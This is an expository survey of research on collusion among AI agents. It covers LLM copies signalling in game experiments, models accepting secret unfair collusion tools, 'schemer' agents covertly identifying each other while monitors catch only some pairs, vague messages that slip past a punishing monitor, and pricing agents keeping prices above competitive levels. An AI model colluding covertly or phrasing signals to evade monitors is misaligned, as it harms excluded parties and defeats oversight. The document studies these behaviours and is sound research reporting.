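Language models can signal in words as well as moves, and experiments on them differ in how much the researchers prompt them to collude. Collusion is instructed if the prompt tells agents to collude, offered if the prompt gives them an opportunity they may decline, and unprompted if they come up with both the aim and the means themselves. Signalling can be classified in the same way. If an agent signals when instructed to, researchers learn that it can signal, but not whether it would do so on its own.

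Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) studied instructed signalling across 26,880 games in *When Numbers Start Talking*. Two copies of the same model played the prisoner's dilemma or one of three related games, once or for ten rounds. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and the prompt gave each copy a cooperative or a selfish personality. Before moving, each agent had to send the other ten numbers of up to three digits, with no assigned meaning. In other conditions, the agents wrote ordinary English, sent nothing, or produced "random" numbers with no mention of communication. As another control, the researchers inserted numbers from a random number generator.

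Ten three-digit numbers could carry about 100 bits, but the agents used very little of this capacity. In single games with ordinary decimal numbers, five symbols made up between 65% and 100% of what they sent, and the most common ones usually came from the game's payoff table. A symbol chosen from a set of five can carry at most 2.3 bits, compared with about 10 for a freely chosen three-digit number.

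Zeng and Rudzicz offered pairs of players in Liar's Bar a tool for colluding, either a private channel or a secret hint. Their baseline offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent could refuse without penalty, and if it accepted, the partner it chose also had to agree. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer.

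Those refusals depended on the wording. When the offer still described the tool as private and exclusive but no longer called it unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz report the same dependence on wording in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. When the offer raised ethical concerns, most of the larger models almost always refused. The goal in the prompt also mattered for some models. Without an instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint 14% of the time instead of 100%, though it still always accepted the channel.

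As a control, the researchers offered useful tools that every player could have on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B accepted these every time, so it did distinguish fair from unfair offers when it refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools as well, so its refusal of the unfair ones is weaker evidence that it made this distinction.

Accepting a tool did not always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97% of the hint offers it accepted. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's hint offers led to an active alliance.

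In the third experiment, the agents had to find out who their partner was. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Who Else Is In?*, placed three, five or seven copies of a model in a simulated workplace chat about a software project. Two of them, the "schemers", were instructed to identify any other schemer but did not know how many there were. The others only had to do their work and report suspicious behaviour. Each schemer could make one private, final guess within 15 rounds, and a trial succeeded if the two named each other. In one condition the prompt also included advice on how to signal discreetly, while in the other the schemers chose their own method.

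| Model | Advice on signalling | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 70.0% | 43.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93.3% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 90.0% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 43.3% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Random guessing | | 25.0% | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Each percentage comes from 30 trials. The last row gives the probability, 1/(N − 1)², that two schemers find each other if each names one of the other N − 1 agents at random. Without advice, only Gemini 2.5 Pro beat this rate. According to the agents' private notes, Claude often held back for fear of detection, while GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other schemer to reveal itself. With advice, Claude did about as well as Gemini, so it was able to find the other schemer, and its zeros without advice show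 that it did not try.

In all three experiments, the researchers supplied the instruction to signal, the tool or the goal, so none of them tests fully unprompted collusion. The OpenAI agents that coordinated over an unsanctioned message board in 2026 are a closer example.

### Whether the signals changed the outcome

A message can contain patterns without affecting the receiver, so Buscemi and colleagues tested whether an agent's move depended on the most frequent number in the message it received. In single games, they found a statistically significant link in 21 of the 60 testable combinations of model, game, personalities and number format. With inserted random numbers, they found no significant link in any of 53 combinations.

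But a link also appeared in 23 of 57 combinations where the agents were only asked for random numbers, so the effect does not require deliberate signalling. The second agent wrote after reading the first agent's numbers, so the link could also arise because the first agent's message influenced both the reply it received and the move it then made. Over ten rounds, the instruction to communicate did seem to matter. A link appeared in 29 of 69 combinations with the instruction, 12 of 63 without it, and 3 of 61 with inserted numbers.

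The effect on cooperation varied by model. In single prisoner's dilemmas between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, cooperation fell from 49% without messages to 34% when the agents were told to send decimal numbers. Two selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated 53% of the time with such numbers but only 2% of the time when they could write English. Inserting random numbers also reduced cooperation between two cooperative Mistral Large agents, from about 95% to 59%, so a change in play after a message does not show that the message meant anything. These games also have no third player who loses when the other two cooperate, so even a successful signal would not amount to collusion. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents were also told that only the penalty from the final round would count, which removes the usual reason to fear retaliation.

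Zeng and Rudzicz found a much clearer effect on the outcome, although they let only four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, continue playing with the tools. In Liar's Bar, the private channel reduced the colluders' challenge rate from 97.6% to 30.7%, while they bluffed only slightly more often. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. About three quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, a game in which players collect apples and must keep a shared river clean for more to grow, the outsiders' scores largely stopped rising once the alliance was active. Neither change appeared in games without the tools.

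The channel gives better evidence of collusion than the hint, because agents with the channel worked out their own arrangements, while those with the hint were following its instruction to spare a partner.

Kaushik and colleagues' workplace trials ended once the schemers had made their guesses, so they show recognition but no collusive action. A separate experiment tested whether a message could lead to collusive action. Two players who already knew their roles started with 40 points each, and each could give up 10 points to take from a passive victim, or pass. If both took, they split 100 points from the victim and finished with 80 each. A player who took alone finished with 30. Before they chose, one of the two sent a public message, and a "cop" who read it could deduct up to 35 points from the sender.

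The second player acted on vague proposals almost as often as on direct ones, and the cop punished the vague ones less. Without the message but with the same payoffs, the second player took much less often, so the message itself affected the outcome. Both partners gained and the victim lost, which makes this collusion under the payoff definition. Writing such messages was harder than choosing them from a list. When GPT-5.1 had to write its own messages under monitoring, it intended to take in only 17 of 50 trials.

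### What the monitors noticed

In 81% to 99% of the reasoning traces for vague messages, the cop identified an attempt to collude, but it often withheld punishment because the wording could have been innocent. A partner can act on weaker evidence than a monitor needs to punish.

In the workplace chats, monitoring models scored the agents or their messages for suspicion. With the threshold set to falsely flag 5% of ordinary agents, the monitors caught between 17% and 45% of the successful pairs that Gemini formed without advice. Monitors given a description of the schemers' usual strategies caught 27% to 54%. Lowering the threshold would catch more, but even a 5% error rate would produce at least one false accusation in about 30% of chats among seven innocent agents, if the errors are independent.

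Buscemi and colleagues recommend that monitors compare agents' messages with true random numbers, because all four models' own random numbers were less evenly spread. The comparison would show that a model had produced the numbers, but not always that it was signalling. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 used a narrower range of symbols when told to communicate than when asked for random numbers. For Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5, the results of the two conditions partly overlapped, so a monitor could mistake a poor attempt at randomness for a signal.

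## Partners in card games

In most card games, players hold cards the others can't see, so partners have more to signal about than in Connect-4 or the prisoner's dilemma. In a game with three or more players, two can also use their bets to move money between themselves or put pressure on another player.

### Going easy, raising in turn and sharing cards

The simplest way to help a partner in poker is to go easy on them, which players call soft play. A player with a strong hand doesn't raise when only the partner remains, or folds to the partner's bet. If the two split their winnings afterwards, they lose nothing by doing this. The colluding agents that Mazrooei and colleagues built add nine tenths of the partner's winnings to their own, so losing 10 chips to the partner counts as a loss of 10 − 9 = 1, while losing 10 chips to an outsider counts as a loss of 10.

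When the last two players in a hand are partners, soft play between them takes nothing from the third player, since it only determines which partner gets the chips. But it hurts the other players when it keeps a partner in the game, as in a tournament where players who run out of chips are eliminated and the prizes depend on who lasts longest.

Partners who take turns raising hurt the third player directly. Suppose A and B are partners, and A, B and C have each put 2 chips into the pot. A bets 2 more, and B, who has a weak hand, raises to 4. C must now pay 4 chips instead of 2 to stay in, and A may raise again. If C folds, the partners win C's 2 chips, whichever of them takes the pot. A player without a partner would not raise with B's hand, because he would probably lose the 4 chips to A. Chips that B loses to A stay with the partners, so the raise costs them money only if C stays in and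 wins.

Both methods use only legal moves, although poker rooms forbid all collusion. They can also be profitable. In a study by Mazrooei and colleagues, colluders gained about 53 thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand against a non-colluding strategy, which the researchers consider enough for long-term profit in human poker.

Partners can also cheat by telling each other their cards. This is worth most in games with many private cards, such as Pot Limit Omaha, where each player holds four. Suppose one card is still to come, and a player needs a heart to complete a hand that would certainly win. She can see eight cards, four of them hearts, so 9 of the 44 unseen cards would help her. She must pay 3 chips to compete for a final pot of 18, and calling earns her on average

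18 × 9/44 − 3 ≈ 0.68 chips.

Suppose a poker player needs a heart, and a partner who has folded tells her that three of his four cards were hearts. Only 6 of the remaining 40 cards would help her, so calling loses 0.30 chips on average and she should fold. If he tells her he had no hearts, calling earns 1.05 chips on average and she should call. In both cases, an outsider sees only an ordinary call or fold.

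In his Utrecht University master's thesis, *Quantifying the Benefit of Card Sharing in Poker*, Groen (2025) modelled Pot Limit Omaha with players who can secretly show each other their cards. He approximated the strategies of colluding and honest players with counterfactual regret minimisation, the self-play method that Mazrooei and colleagues also used, and found significant advantages for the colluders. The size of the colluders' advantage is an estimate, because this method may not find the best strategies with three or more players.

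### Agreeing on a plan before the deal

Partners who can't talk during a game can still meet beforehand. Game theorists study this case as an adversarial team game, in which a team with a shared payoff plays against one opponent who loses whatever the team wins.

Von Stengel and Koller introduced the basic solution, the team-maxmin equilibrium, in 1997. Each team member chooses a randomised strategy, and the members randomise independently. They pick the strategies that give the team the highest payoff against an opponent who responds as well as possible:

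v(independent) = max over x₁, x₂ of min over y of u(x₁, x₂, y),

where x₁ and x₂ are the partners' strategies, y is the opponent's and u is the team's expected payoff. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), no Nash equilibrium of the game is better for the team than this one, and some are much worse.

The team can often do better by randomising jointly. Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, extended the theory to games with several moves and hidden information, such as poker. In their version of joint planning, the partners write down a list of joint plans before the game. Each joint plan fixes what both partners will do in every situation. Just before play, they draw one plan at random, with probabilities μ that they have chosen in advance, and both follow it:

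v(joint) = max over μ of min over y of u(μ, y).

In a simplified version of one of their examples, an opponent secretly picks heads or tails. Each of the two partners then picks heads or tails without seeing the other picks. The team wins 1 if both partners match the opponent, and 0 otherwise.

If the partners choose heads independently with probabilities p and q, they win with probability pq when the opponent picks heads and (1 − p)(1 − q) when the opponent picks tails. The product of these two numbers is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. The partners reach 1/4 by each tossing a fair coin, but half the time their coins disagree and they cannot win.

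If the partners toss one coin beforehand and both play the result, they win half the time whatever the opponent does. With ten options instead of two, they win one time in ten if they agree on a random choice beforehand, and only one time in a hundred if they choose independently.

Communication during the game helps the team even more. Suppose the team has a third member who makes no choices but sees what the opponent picked. The team always wins if this "spy" can tell the others, and otherwise is back to winning at most half the time. A poker player who has folded and tells his partner what cards he held has much the same role.

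The joint plan keeps its value even if the opponent knows that the partners are colluding, which plans they are choosing between, and the probability of each. Only the result of the draw must stay secret. If the opponent learned that the shared coin had come up heads, she would pick tails and the team would win nothing.

Partners can hide a signal in a legal bet. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2018), in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, point out that partners can agree in advance to use certain public actions to show which cards they hold. Suppose a player is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand. Under one plan he raises with strong hands and calls with weak ones, and under the other he does the reverse. If the partners choose between the plans with a secret coin toss, his partner can tell from his bet whether his hand is strong,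 while an opponent who knows both plans learns nothing about his hand from it. In real poker, raising with weak hands costs money, so the partners must weigh the value of the information against those losses.

The theory assumes that the partners share their payoff, so neither can gain by abandoning the plan and neither needs to threaten the other. Joint planning is therefore a poor model for two players who keep their own winnings, since one might earn more by betraying the other.

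### What joint plans earn in small poker games

Joint plans are hard to compute. A team can be treated as a single player who sees one hand in the first seat, then forgets it and sees another on moving to the third seat, but standard methods for two-player games assume that players remember what they knew. Independent play is no easier to optimise, and *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) notes that the best independent strategies may involve irrational probabilities. The problem is easiest when partners can communicate freely throughout the game, because they then share all their information and act as one player who does not forget.

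Farina and colleagues got around the problem with an algorithm called fictitious team-play. It repeats two steps:

1. Compute the team's best joint plan against the opponent's average play so far, and add it to the team's average.
2. Compute the opponent's best response to the team's average play, and add it to the opponent's average.

The averages converge to an optimal joint strategy and an optimal defence. The researchers tested the algorithm on three-player versions of Kuhn poker, where each player gets one card and there is one short round of betting, and Leduc poker, which adds a shared card and a second round. In Kuhn poker with seven card ranks, the algorithm took about six and a half minutes to come within 1% of the optimum, while the earlier algorithm of Celli and Gatti took almost three hours to find an exact solution. But that is 1% of the 6-chip range between the team's largest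 possible win and largest possible loss, or 0.06 chips, which is about as much as the team could expect to win in that game.

*Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021) presents a later algorithm that gives exact values. The algorithm starts with a small set of joint plans, looks for the plan that would most improve the team's guaranteed result, adds it, and repeats until no new plan helps. The table shows the partners' combined winnings in chips per hand against an opponent who defends as well as possible. The last column averages over the opponent's three seats.

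| Game | Opponent moves first | Opponent moves second | Opponent moves third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 3 ranks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kuhn, 4 ranks | 0.038 | 0.027 | −0.042 | 0.008 |
| Kuhn, 12 ranks | 0.066 | 0.038 | −0.014 | 0.030 |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 raise | 0.277 | 0.345 | 0.293 | 0.305 |
| Leduc, 4 ranks, 1 raise | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.085 | 0.123 |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 2 raises | 0.836 | 0.971 | 0.836 | 0.881 |

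The individual columns mix the gain from collusion with the advantage of a good seat. In Kuhn poker with four ranks, two perfectly coordinated partners still lose money to an opponent who moves last. The average is a fairer measure, because three identical players who rotated through the seats without colluding would each break even. On average, the partners gain nothing from colluding in the smallest Kuhn game and very little in the next, but almost a chip per hand in the Leduc game with two raises.

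Most of the gain comes from a few plans. In that Leduc game with the opponent moving first, the partners can guarantee 0.245 chips with one plan, 0.704 with two and 0.798 with three, compared with 0.836 with unlimited plans. Each of these plans fixes all of one partner's moves and lets the other randomise. Two people could memorise three plans, or two programs could store them with a shared random seed, as the Connect-4 programs stored a shared secret number.

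How much joint planning matters in other games is less clear. Celli and Gatti proved that the ratio between a team's payoff when it communicates during play and its payoff when it only plans beforehand can grow without limit as games get larger. But in random three-player games large enough for that ratio to exceed 45 in the worst case, the average was below 2. These games are all tiny. The exact algorithm of 2021 failed to solve one version of liar's dice with four-sided dice within six hours, and full-size poker is vastly larger. Researchers are still looking for more compact ways to represent a team's strategies, as in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026). But colluders in real games only need a plan that beats playing alone, even if it isn't optimal.

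### Bridge: signals that opponents are entitled to understand

*Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) gives colluding poker players and bridge partners as examples of a team facing an opponent. The mathematics of the two cases may be similar, but bridge is played by two open partnerships, whose members are supposed to exchange information through their bids and cards.

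Many bids have conventional meanings. For example, after their partner opens with one no-trump, many players bid two clubs to ask whether the partner holds four hearts or four spades. The bidder need not hold any clubs. The laws of bridge allow such agreements as long as the opponents can find out what they mean. Partners may not signal in other ways, such as by tone of voice or how they place their cards on the table.

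Bridge's disclosure rules remove much of the benefit of a secret random draw. If partners tossed a coin before each deal to decide what a bid would mean, they would have to tell their opponents how it landed. Some bridge organisations also ban encrypted signals, whose meaning depends on something that only the two partners know from their cards. Farina and colleagues give bridge defence as an application of joint planning, but their solution relies on hiding the draw from the opponent, so following it could break these rules.

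An undisclosed agreement should leave a statistical trace, because the signal must depend on the sender's hidden cards. Suppose an investigator suspects that a player lays a card upright when holding an honour (a high card) in that suit, and sideways otherwise. If there is no code and the two orientations are equally common, each has an even chance of matching the prediction. The probability of at least 18 matches in 20 deals is then

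(190 + 20 + 1)/2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 5,000. But if the investigator found this code by trying a thousand possible codes on the same 20 deals, a match this good would be much less surprising. The remedy is to fix the code first and test it on deals that played no part in finding it. If the orientations are not equally common, the investigator can shuffle them among the deals many times and count how often chance does as well as the real record.

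This would show that the signal carried information, but not that the partner used it. To test that, the investigator needs to find deals in which the information would change the partner's best play, and check whether the partner played accordingly. The same approach works for a bid that means something different from what the players disclosed. The investigator compares the disclosed meaning with the hands on which the players made the bid, then checks whether the partner's replies better fit the disclosed meaning or the one those hands suggest.

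The best-known case involves Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, two of the world's top-ranked bridge players. In 2015, players who studied videos of their matches alleged that the pair used the orientation of a card to show whether they held an honour in the suit. The European Bridge League banned them in 2016. The Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the ban in 2018, finding that the league had not proved its case to the required standard.

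### Hanabi: private conventions without a victim

In Hanabi, all the players are on the same team. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each can see everyone's cards but their own. They try to play the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can spend one of a limited supply of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. Good players agree on conventions that give a hint an extra meaning, such as "play this card now", beyond its literal one.

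Agents that learn Hanabi through self-play invent conventions. In one training run, a hint about red may come to mean "play your newest card", while in another run of the same program a hint about blue means this. Agents from the same run play well together, but they misread agents from the other run. Hu, Lerer and colleagues reported in 2020 that agents which scored about 24 with their training partners averaged less than 3 with partners from separate runs.

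Their response was a training method called other-play. A simple game shows how it works. Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive a reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they get nothing. Agents trained together through self-play will usually settle on one of the nine levers worth 1. But if two agents from separate runs have each settled on one of these nine at random, they will match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would do far better to choose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, and receive 0.9.

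Other-play finds this solution by randomly relabelling whatever is interchangeable in the game every time the agent plays with its training partner. Formally, it looks for the policy π that maximises

the average over relabellings φ of J(π, φ(π)),

where J is the team's score and φ(π) is the same policy with the labels changed. When the training program keeps shuffling the nine equal levers, a habit of choosing the third one earns only 0.11 on average, so the agent learns to choose the tenth. In Hanabi the interchangeable labels are the colours. An agent can no longer rely on red meaning something that blue doesn't, though it can still use conventions that treat all colours alike. Hu and colleagues found that other-play raised the average score with partners from separate runs to about 15.

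Other-play requires the designer to specify which labels are interchangeable. It also provides no way to choose between two equally good conventions when no relabelling turns one into the other, so separate runs can still end up with different ones.

By 2025, researchers were testing Hanabi agents with a wider range of partners. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) pairs agents with simulated human partners trained on records of human games, and gives entrants only a small set of those games. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes an agent that reads the game as text and plays in teams of two to five. The agent can also cooperate with other trained agents that can't cooperate with one another.

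Hanabi agents develop private conventions simply because they always train with the same partner, without any instruction to hide what they mean. This isn't collusion, because it harms nobody. But two poker agents trained together for their joint winnings could develop a code in the same way, and that would harm their opponents.

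## Pricing games and auctions: collusion by reward and punishment

Competing sellers normally keep their own profits, unlike card partners who split their winnings, so each seller could earn more for a while by undercutting the others.

Economists study collusion with a repeated pricing game. In every period, two or more firms set their prices at the same time, customers decide what to buy, and each firm then sees what the others charged. The competitive price is what firms would charge in the Nash equilibrium of a one-period game, and the monopoly price is what they would charge if one owner controlled them all.

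### What undercutting earns

Calvano and colleagues used a standard model of demand in which cheaper products sell more but never capture every customer. With two firms, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The number μ, here 0.25, measures how different the products are. The smaller it is, the more customers a price cut attracts. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1 earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. In a market of 100 customers, the profits are:

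| Situation | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both competitive | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

Firm 1 gains 7.4 in the period when it undercuts the monopoly price. If both firms then charge the competitive price for one period before raising prices again, firm 1 loses 11.5, or 10.9 when discounted by a factor of 0.95. A short price war can therefore be enough to deter a cut.

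### Q-learners that answer a price cut

Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a Q-learner that stored the last pair of prices but had no information about demand. It could set prices from 1.43 to 1.97, and the discount factor was 0.95.

The agents began by choosing prices at random and did so less often over time, with probability e^(−βt) after t periods. The researchers tried every combination of 100 values of β and 100 values of the learning rate α, running 1,000 sessions for each. They looked most closely at α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004, where an agent chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% of the time after a million. A session ended when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 consecutive periods.

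Nearly all sessions reached that point. The outcome index averaged between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on α and β, and was 0.85 in the main experiment. The agents settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on two different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, their prices moved in a repeating cycle.

Prices were much lower when the agents had no means of punishing or little reason to fear punishment. Agents without memory earned only slightly more than the spacing of the price grid would explain. With a discount factor of 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. In about half of the main experiment's sessions, each agent's final policy was a best response to the other's in the situations that arose. On average, an agent could have gained only about 0.2% by switching to its best response.

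The researchers then tested directly how the trained agents would respond to a price cut. They forced one agent to undercut for one period, then let both follow their learned policies. In the next period, the rival cut its price by about 13% (for example, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54), whether the forced cut had been large or small. The agent that had undercut also charged a low price in that period, as if it expected the response. In most cases, both prices were back at their old level after five to seven periods.

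More than 95% of these forced cuts were unprofitable, and they typically cost the undercutting agent 3% to 4% of its discounted profits. After a small forced cut, both agents lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as a punishment but is hard to explain as a drift back to the earlier prices. Even at their lowest, the prices stayed above the competitive level, so the punishment was milder than it could have been.

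The agents still colluded to some extent when the researchers made the market more complicated:

| Market | Outcome index |
|---|---|
| Two firms, main experiment | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| Two firms, 100 possible prices | 0.70 |
| Two firms, large random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| Two firms, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 0.71 |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

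Random entry also weakened the punishments, making a sizable fraction of price cuts profitable. With three or four firms, punishments lasted longer and were generally harsher than with two. Early laboratory experiments with people often found tacit collusion between two sellers but rarely among three, though later results were more mixed.

The main practical limitation is that the agents learned slowly. They needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which would take years even if they changed prices every few minutes. Their profits started to rise well before they settled.

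### Language models in the same market

A language model can set prices without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set the prices for both firms in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, each agent received its costs, the past 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself in the previous period. The agents could not send each other messages, and they were not told the demand formula or that their competitor was a program.

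The researchers compared two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion or retaliation. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore. The "profit prompt" added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually sells more.

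In 21 runs with each prompt, the agents generally ended up charging more than the competitive price. With the profit prompt, their profits came close to the monopoly level, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and average profits correspond to an outcome index of 0.55. The researchers repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. This newer model also priced above the competitive level, with an average price of 1.79 and profits that correspond to an index of 0.43.

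Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it found the monopoly price in all three test runs when it was the only seller. The high prices are therefore less likely to have come from a general inability to find profitable prices. But an agent that always priced as though it had no competitor would also pass this test, and two such agents would keep prices high without threatening each other.

Fish and colleagues call the result collusion because they define the term broadly, as prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without anyone designing them to. They looked for evidence of punishment first in the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of these 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

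To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers returned saved runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, or about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower. They erased the agent's other notes in both cases, so losing those notes cannot explain the opposite effects.

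These trials show that a worry about price wars can raise an agent's price, but few of the original notes mentioned price wars, so this worry may explain little of the overall markup. Fish and colleagues suggest that agents with the profit prompt were inclined to avoid price wars even when they did not write about them. Their evidence is that the inserted sentences raised these agents' prices by only 0.020, compared with 0.058 for the other agents. The smaller increase may also have occurred because the agents with the profit prompt had less room to raise their prices.

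The researchers also estimated how much each agent's price depended on the two prices from the period before:

price now = constant + γ × (own last price) + λ × (competitor's last price).

With the profit prompt, γ was 0.48 and λ was 0.10, compared with 0.28 and 0.02 with the undercutting prompt. Fish and colleagues interpret the positive λ as reward and punishment, and the positive γ as a sign that both last for several periods.

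A positive λ is weak evidence of punishment, though, because a firm that cares only about current profit also lowers its price when its rival does. In this market, such a firm's best response is 1.66 when the rival charges 1.92, and 1.47 when the rival charges 1.47, so it follows about 42% of a cut. The agents with the profit prompt followed 10% of a cut at first and about 20% in the long run if the cut was permanent (0.10/(1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.2), which is less than a firm with no interest in punishment would. Tran and Yu (2026) used forced price cuts instead in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and confirmed that Q-learners punish in this game, but found that prompted language models rarely do.

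In one of two further experiments on whether the threat of a price war deterred the agents, Fish and colleagues told them that earlier profits were preferable to later ones, which should make that threat weaker. Prices barely changed (1.685 on average, compared with 1.689), and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. This result doesn't rule out deterrence, because the prompt gave no discount factor, and the threat of permanent retaliation works in this market at any discount factor above about 0.40.

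In the other experiment, an agent with the profit prompt competed against one with the undercutting prompt. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutting agent charged less than its competitor and earned more. The profit agent charged less than it would have against a copy of itself, but not enough to take away the undercutting agent's advantage. The undercutting agent might have earned even more if both had kept their prices high.

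Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using the same market and prompts, and found lower prices. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive price. Prompt wording therefore affected prices in this model too, but the original finding of high prices under both prompts did not replicate.

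Garra also tried three ways of bringing prices down. Warning the agents in the prompt reduced prices, but not all the way to the competitive level. Charging agents expected damages for high prices brought prices close to that level among agents with the profit prompt. Adding a third seller that set random prices had the largest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level for a three-seller market. These price drops don't show why prices had been high, since the same measures could work both on agents that collude and on agents that price badly.

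### Dividing the market instead of fixing the price

Firms that sell several products can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin and colleagues studied this in a Cournot game, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

Firms can earn more by dividing products between them than by competing. Suppose two firms can each make two products at no cost, and each product sells for 12 minus its total output. In the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units of each product, both products sell for 4, and each firm earns 32. If each firm specialises in a different product, it makes 6 units, sells them for 6 each and earns 36. But a firm could then add 3 units of its rival's product, sell them for 3 each and earn 45 in total, while its rival's profit falls to 18. As in the pricing game, both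 firms earn more if they cooperate than if they compete, but each can earn even more by deviating while the other cooperates.

*Institutional AI* (2026) uses the market from the 2024 study for its own experiments. It reports that the language-model firms in that study divided the market by specialising, without communicating directly. The firms had persistent memory, so they could have learned to respond to each other's past choices.

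Firms can specialise without colluding. If one firm makes a product much more cheaply than the other, competition alone would lead it to make most of that product. Researchers therefore need to compare the observed division of the market with the competitive equilibrium for the firms' actual costs. They would also have to make one firm enter the other's market and observe the response to learn whether a threat sustains the division.

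### Why the auction format matters

Bidders in an auction have a similar reason to hold back, since the winner pays less when everyone bids low. The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions, but pays their own bid in the first and the second-highest bid in the second. Banchio and Skrzypacz reported in 2022 that Q-learners came to bid well below what the item was worth to them in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions. They attributed the difference to what happens when a bidder experiments with a low bid.

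Suppose two bidders each value an item at 10 and bid in whole numbers, with ties broken at random. If both bid 9, each earns 0.5 on average, so neither loses much by trying something else. Now one of them drops to 3. The other's profit depends on the format:

| Other bidder's bid | Profit in a first-price auction | Profit in a second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |

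When one bidder experiments by dropping its bid to 3 in the first-price auction, the other earns the most by lowering its own bid to 4, just above the low bid. One bidder's experiment can therefore bring both bids down. The bids may rise gradually as the bidders outbid each other, but another experiment can lower them again. In the second-price auction, the other bidder earns 7 with any winning bid, so it has no reason to lower its bid. The bidder that dropped to 3 keeps losing and has to raise its bid to win.

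This process doesn't require either bidder to threaten the other or even remember its last bid, so low bids in a first-price auction are not evidence of punishment.

A second-price auction makes collusion easier for bidders who can agree on a winner beforehand. If the chosen winner bids 10 and the other bidder bids 1, the winner pays 1. The other bidder gains nothing by breaking the agreement, because it would have to pay 10 to win. In a first-price auction, the chosen winner profits only by bidding low, so the other bidder can outbid it cheaply. A seller worried about an organised ring might therefore choose a different format from one worried about learning programs.

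Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that first-price bidding became more competitive when bidders learned the lowest bid that would have won. Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 this information in first-price auctions with two bidders, and again varied the prompt. When told that lower bids mean lower payments, the bidders often bid well below the item's value and earned an average of 11.5% of it. When told instead that higher bids win more often, they earned 0.6%. Two bidders who always tied at almost nothing would each earn about 50%, so even 11.5% is less than a quarter of the profit from full collusion. The researchers ran only 12 auction series with each prompt and did not test a second-price format, so we cannot tell from their results whether language models respond to the format as Q-learners do.

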